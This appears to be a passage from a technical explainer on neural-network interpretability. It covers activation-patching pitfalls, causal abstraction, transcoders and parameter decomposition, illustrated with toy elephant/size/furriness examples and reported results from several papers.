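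Suppose that a network's output equals the second number in a two-number activation vector. The first number is disconnected, so it doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, staying at 0 for both inputs considered here. One input gives (0, 0) and the other gives (1, 0), so both outputs are 0. Patching the first input with the second input's value along the direction (0.71, 0.71) raises the readout along that direction from 0 to 0.71. This adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.5, 0.5), to the activation vector, so the output rises to 0.5. A researcher might conclude that the direction carries the difference between the two inputs, although replacing the whole activation vector would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0.

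Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in a language model that had to choose the correct name to complete a sentence. They looked at the neurons of one layer, where, as in the example with x², many directions have no effect on the layer's output. Patching along one direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching all the neurons in the layer slightly increased that preference, by 8%. The part of the direction that has no effect on later layers distinguished the two types of prompt much better than the part that produced the effect.

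A larger effect than that of patching the whole layer is a warning sign, but it isn't conclusive. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that another direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated, also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation vector at the same place. Checking that the patch is small isn't enough either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activation vectors. In the example, the patch has length 0.71 and the full difference has length 1. A better check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along what remains. In the example, this leaves the direction (0, 1), along which the two inputs don't differ, so the effect disappears.

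Wu and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such effects can still be meaningful. Whether they are depends on the question being asked. The patch shows that later layers would respond to the dormant direction if it changed, but not that the network uses that direction to tell these two inputs apart.

### When any mapping is allowed

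Causal abstraction is a formal version of these tests. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, such as "find the subject, check whether it is plural, choose the verb", and a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal states. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The mapping is usually linear, with each variable corresponding to a direction or subspace.

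Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that the standard becomes trivial without such a restriction. They proved that a suitable mapping exists between any algorithm and any network that meets some modest conditions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the network must solve the task, be large enough for the algorithm to fit in it, and have layers that lose roughly no information. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful mapping can reconstruct the input and perform the algorithm's computation itself.

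In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, sufficiently complex mappings achieved nearly perfect matches even for networks that couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close only for the fully trained network, and their success roughly followed the network's own performance. So restricting the mappings to linear ones affects which networks match well. Sutter and colleagues also suggest testing mappings on new data, because a complex mapping may memorize its training examples.

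The theorem doesn't show that a network represents the variables of every algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that such results place no limits on the mapping and don't explain how the network's states represent anything. Saying that a network's computation depends on a feature therefore means little until a researcher specifies how the network is supposed to read that feature. Bushnaq's requirement that projection should recover a feature's value is one way to specify this.

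*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear mappings can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. More flexible mappings make these false matches more likely. A false match doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the model might represent it in a way that no linear mapping captures. One way to check a supposed verb-number feature is to change only the subject's gender, which should not affect the verb's form.

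## Finding features from the network's computations

Interventions test a feature that someone has already proposed. Several methods instead start from the network's computations, so that they never propose a direction that no later layer uses. Most of them still learn a single dictionary of features for each layer. Parameter decomposition doesn't, but it raises the same question of whether there is only one way to decompose the weights.

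### A basis chosen by its effects

One early attempt kept to a basis in the strict sense. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, set superposition aside and tested a simpler possibility, that a network has no more features than dimensions, along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Their method works backwards from the last layer:

1. Find the principal components of a layer's activation vectors, drop those with almost no variation, and rescale the rest so that the vectors vary equally along each.
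2. For every input, calculate how much each feature of the next layer would change if the activation vector moved slightly in each direction.
3. From all these sensitivities together, find the perpendicular directions to which the next layer responds most strongly. These become the new basis, and directions with no effect drop out.

The researchers then measured how strongly each direction influences each direction in the next layer, and deleted the weakest connections until performance suffered. In an image classifier and a small transformer that does modular addition, the new basis needed fewer connections than the principal components did. In two small language models, GPT-2 small and Tinystories-1M, the connections stayed fairly dense, and the directions were no easier to interpret than principal components.

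Suppose three neurons read a two-dimensional activation vector along the directions for elephant, (0.8, 0.6), size, (1, 0), and furriness, (0, 1). A basis of the plane has only two directions, so in any basis at least one neuron connects to both. If the activations vary equally in all directions and all three neurons respond linearly, the method returns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The elephant neuron then has one connection and the other two neurons have two each, for a total of five. The basis of size and furriness gives only four, so the method doesn't find the sparsest connections here. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't proved it always would.

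### Dictionaries trained on later effects

End-to-end sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow more directions than dimensions. An end-to-end SAE puts its reconstructed vector back into the network and is trained to keep the network's output, rather than the vector, close to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, describe the aim as finding directions that reproduce the output and the activations of other layers using as few of them as possible.

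This approach handles one of the critics' cases. If later layers use only x + 3y, the SAE can get both x and y wrong as long as x + 3y is right, so it need not describe the curve y = x². But the approach doesn't solve the elephant case. The three neurons there read directions that span the plane, so the rebuilt vector must equal the original, and the sparsity penalty again favours using the elephant latent alone.

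A transcoder imitates a layer's computation. It computes a few active latents from the layer's input and predicts the layer's output as a sum of their directions. Each latent reads from one space and writes to another, and only the output has to be a sum of latent directions. A transcoder could therefore use one latent for each of the three neurons without counting anything twice.

Training for sparsity discourages this solution, because all three latents would be active on a text about an elephant, whereas a single elephant latent could write all three neuron outputs (1, 0.8 and 0.6). The size neuron's output would then come from an elephant latent on one text and a house latent on another, and with a thousand animals it could be spread over a thousand latents. Braun and colleagues describe the extreme case of a layer that only applies a linear map. A transcoder can keep describing even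 this simple layer with more and finer latents.

Cross-layer transcoders remove a different kind of repetition. If four layers in a row strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders need a latent for it in each layer. A cross-layer latent reads the activation vector at one layer and has a separate output direction for that layer and each later one, so a single latent can cover all four. This shortens the description, but if the later layers recompute the feature, the merged latent hides those steps. The transcoder still reconstructs each layer's output as one sum over one set of latents, so latents for animals and latents for attributes still compete to contribute to it.

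Training on the final output also introduces a problem. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four neuron layers of their small language model with transcoders trained to preserve its output. During training, some of these transcoders received the original activations, and others received activations altered by transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose from its original value of 2.71.

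| Training condition | Tested in the same condition | Tested in the other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | As little as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Altered activations | As little as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. If each had copied its layer's computation, the condition would hardly have mattered. Parameter decomposition gave an increase of 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition. This was worse than the best transcoders in their own condition, but it varied much less across conditions.

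### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for components, which are vectors of the same length that add up to it. Braun and colleagues set three requirements in their 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition:

1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
2. Minimality: on any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output.
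3. Simplicity: each component involves few layers and has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it reads, so a rank-one matrix reads along one direction and writes along one direction.

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up the k components with the largest effects and runs the network with only those weights. Training reduces the difference between the sum of all components and the original weights, the difference between the reduced network's output and the original output, and a penalty on the components' rank.

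Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

| Network | Task | Components found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Recover each feature | One per feature; average cosine with the true weights 0.998 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Recover each feature | One per feature; average cosine 0.996 |
| One layer of 50 neurons | Compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs | One per input |
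| Two layers of 25 neurons | Compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs | Mostly one per input, spread over both layers |

The components in the first two networks were 6% to 11% too short, and some components in the last two also handled part of a second input's computation. The method also required a lot of computation, because every component was as large as the whole network, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings.

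### Three readouts from one matrix

The weight matrix of the three neurons that read elephant, size and furriness has three rows, and it splits into three rank-one parts, one for each neuron.

| | Weights into the elephant neuron | Weights into the size neuron | Weights into the furriness neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Part 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
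| Sum | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The parts add up to the matrix exactly. As lists of six weights they are perpendicular, so none is a weighted sum of the others, and the split of the weights is non-redundant. But the parts read three directions in a two-dimensional space, and the first is 0.8 times the second plus 0.6 times the third, so the set of features they read is redundant. On a text about an elephant, the parts supply 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to their neurons. This doesn't count any input twice, because the parts add up to the neurons' inputs, whereas a dictionary's terms have to add up to the activation vector.

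Braun and colleagues make the same point about their first network, whose five components write along five directions in a two-dimensional space but are linearly independent as vectors of weights. They expect this to hold generally, since a network can't implement more separate mechanisms than it has weights.

They also propose defining features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination, and both "elephant" and "size" can be features. They similarly suggest that the Einstein latent's direction overlaps with those of physics latents because the network applies its physics mechanisms to activations along that direction. If so, a dictionary that removed the overlap would lose information about how the network works.

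### Choosing among the possible splits

An obvious objection is that a matrix can be split in many ways. The example has at least two other exact splits, each with only two parts. In one, the first part reads size and sends 0.8 of it to the elephant neuron and all of it to the size neuron, while the second reads furriness and sends 0.6 of it to the elephant neuron and all of it to the furriness neuron. In the other, the first part reads (0.8, 0.6) and writes 1, 0.8 and 0.6 to the three neurons, while the second reads (−0.6, 0.8) and writes 0, −0.6 and 0.8. All of these splits reproduce the matrix exactly, so faithfulness can't be used to choose between them.

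Minimality can be used to find features from a network's computations, but the features found this way depend on the texts and on which neurons matter for each text. The table counts the parts that the output depends on.

| Text | Neurons that matter | One part per neuron | One part per attribute | Elephant and the direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | Elephant | 1 | 2 | 1 |
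| Elephant | All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Large house | Size | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fur coat | Furriness | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the first, third and fourth kinds of text are equally common and the second never occurs. The average counts are 1, 1.33 and 1.67, so minimality favours one part per neuron. If the second kind replaces the first, the averages are 1.67, 1.33 and 1.67, and minimality favours the attributes. The split that keeps "elephant", "size" and "furriness" apart therefore has the lowest average only if the network tends to use these three parts on different inputs.

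With many animals, faithfulness rules out a decomposition with one part per animal in which each part supplies every attribute circuit with that animal's full attribute value, as a transcoder latent might. If the 1,000 animal directions are spread evenly over 50 dimensions, those parts would add up to about 20 times the actual weights of the attribute circuits, because 1,000/50 = 20. A transcoder's latents don't have to add up to the network's weights.

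But faithfulness and a small number of components per input are still not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that meets both conditions but is only a lookup table. It has one made-up component for each training text, which reproduces the network's output on that text alone, and a final component that no text uses, which makes the sum exact.

They exclude the lookup table with a stricter rule, which requires that the parts a text doesn't need can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails because leaving on a few components meant for other texts would ruin the answer. The rule also discourages feature splitting. If training divided one mechanism into many specialized parts and marked only one as needed on each text, leaving the others on would make the layer's output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

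### What changes when the rule changes

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applies this stricter rule. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, which take far less memory, and drops the fixed number k. A small extra network predicts each part's causal importance on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens every part by a random amount, up to a limit set by its importance. It penalizes any change in the output, and it penalizes high importance to keep the number of parts marked as needed as small as possible.

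The new rule recovered the known parts of the simple networks more accurately, with average cosines of 1.000 and lengths within about 3% of the correct ones. In the network of 50 neurons and 100 inputs, both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one per input. For the output weights, the older method found about 100 components, but the new one found a single component of rank 50, active on every input. The researchers think the older result was wrong because k was badly chosen.

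The researchers' own answer also depends on a setting, the size of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was small, one input activated many parts. When it was large, the rank-50 component broke up into roughly one part per input, but many of these parts were also slightly important for other inputs, and the output became less accurate. The researchers could recognize the right setting partly because they knew the task, an advantage nobody has with a language model.

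The 2026 method also penalises parts that are important too often. Suppose a neuron reads "cat" and "car" along different directions, and a batch of eight tokens has two about cats and two about cars. One part that reads both is important on four tokens, while two separate parts are important on two tokens each. The total count is four either way, so the old rule scores both options equally. The new penalty for a part that is important on n tokens is n × log₂(1 + n). This comes to 9.3 for the combined part and 6.3 in total for the two separate ones, so the new penalty favours two separate parts.

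The same penalty leaves the elephant part whole. Splitting it into a size half and a furriness half would make both halves important on every elephant token, raising the penalty for two such tokens from 3.2 to 6.3. The penalty is a sensible way to treat "cat or car" differently from "elephant", but not the only one. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error, and that they have no general measure of how simple a part is.

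Grouping parts into larger components requires choosing a constant, α, that sets the tradeoff between the number of bits needed to name the active components and the size of those components. With 10,000 components and α = 10, their procedure would merge two equally common rank-one parts if each is needed on at least about 60% of the tokens that need the other. With α = 1, the threshold would be about 13%. They didn't tune α carefully, and mostly interpreted the parts without grouping them.

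One related method drops the faithfulness requirement, so its directions in parameter space don't have to add up to the network's weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, compare the network's output on one input with its output on another random input, and calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the difference. They then look for a set of low-rank directions, a few of which can approximately reconstruct these sensitivities for any pair of inputs. On the network with five features in two dimensions, they found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19% that they attribute to interference. Dropping the faithfulness requirement removes one limit on how many overlapping directions the method can return.

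### A decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 method to their four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. They left the table of token vectors whole and split the other 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, into 38,912 rank-one parts. About 10,000 of these parts stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unneeded parts. Without this adversary, a decomposition can pass tests with random changes and still fail badly on a few combinations. But giving the adversary complete freedom would make the test too strict. It could keep every inactive circuit whose interference pushes the output one way and remove those that push it the other way, turning harmless noise into a large error. In the final tests, the researchers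 therefore make the adversary use the same choice of what to weaken for a whole batch of texts.

The results are mixed. With all its parts switched on, the decomposed model has a loss of 2.72, against the original's 2.71. With only the parts marked as needed, the loss is 2.94 to 3.02, about the same as the original's after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary does moderate damage after 20 steps of search, when the difference in predictions (KL divergence) is 0.83, but after 320 steps the difference is 40.

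The clearest gain is that parameter decomposition doesn't use more parts when more are allowed. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts as in the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders used nearly every latent they had. In transcoders trained separately on each layer, 57% of the latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 had more than one close match in a dictionary of about 32,000. The comparable figure for parameter decomposition was 2.7%.

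Training with different random seeds still gave different parts. To measure this, the researchers matched each part or latent in one run with its most similar counterpart in another and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Method | Average best cosine between seeds |
|---|---|
| Transcoders, trained to rebuild activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained to rebuild activations | 0.61 |
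| Transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition, directions read | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, directions written | 0.48 |
| Parameter decomposition, whole parts | 0.28 |

The score for whole parts is low partly because it multiplies the cosines of the two directions, and it is far above the 0.01 of untrained parts. Even so, the decomposition is clearly not unique in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all faithful to it, rather than a single correct set. They also think agreement between seeds matters less than faithfulness. That is reasonable, but it means one run can't settle which directions the model's circuits read.

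The published numbers don't show whether the parts read an overcomplete set of directions, as the three neurons do. In the second layer's attention block, 15 of the parts in use read the incoming activation vector for queries, 48 for keys and 226 for values. These 289 directions lie in a space of 768 dimensions, so they could all be linearly independent. The method permits overlapping readouts, but this layer has enough dimensions to fit its parts without them.

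The parts also do not fully explain the computation. They show what each weight matrix reads and writes, and the researchers' graphs show how strongly one part influences another but not what function the neurons in between compute. In a May 2026 post, Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that in larger models the parts are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing the model.

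### Subspaces without fixed directions

The 50 rank-one parts of the rank-50 component don't line up with any particular directions. The researchers accept this because the parts are always active together and only their sum matters. Another solution could be to treat activation space the same way, by dividing it into orthogonal subspaces without choosing directions inside them. Bushnaq and colleagues mentioned a version of this in 2024, in which some subspaces hold many sparse features and others hold a few dense ones.

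In 2025, Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn proposed learning such a division from activation vectors alone. Their method rotates the space, cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation until each vector is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block. Suppose that one plane represents which of ten animals a text mentions and another plane which of ten places, with all combinations equally common. Each correct block then contains ten different points, while a block that mixes the two planes can contain 100. In a sample of 50 texts, a vector has an exact match within a block about 99% of the time when there are ten points and 39% when there are 100, so the method favours the correct blocks.

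Dividing the activation space into blocks removes the double counting. In Bushnaq's example, the animals and the attributes would share one 50-dimensional block, and the activation vector is exactly the sum of its projections on the blocks. Elephant circuits and size circuits can read different directions inside the block, and neither group has to be the official set of features. However, the division doesn't identify which directions those circuits read, and a researcher tracing them needs to know that. Because the method uses only activations, researchers also have to check the blocks against the network's computations. Huang and Hahn compared their blocks with known circuits in GPT-2 and found a strong connection.

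A layer can also hold only a limited number of orthogonal blocks. In the critics' example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each in its own ten-dimensional subspace. Only 4,000 orthogonal blocks of that size fit in the layer, so most of the functions would have to share blocks. Dividing the layer into separate blocks would therefore misdescribe the functions in much the same way that a basis misdescribes features in superposition.
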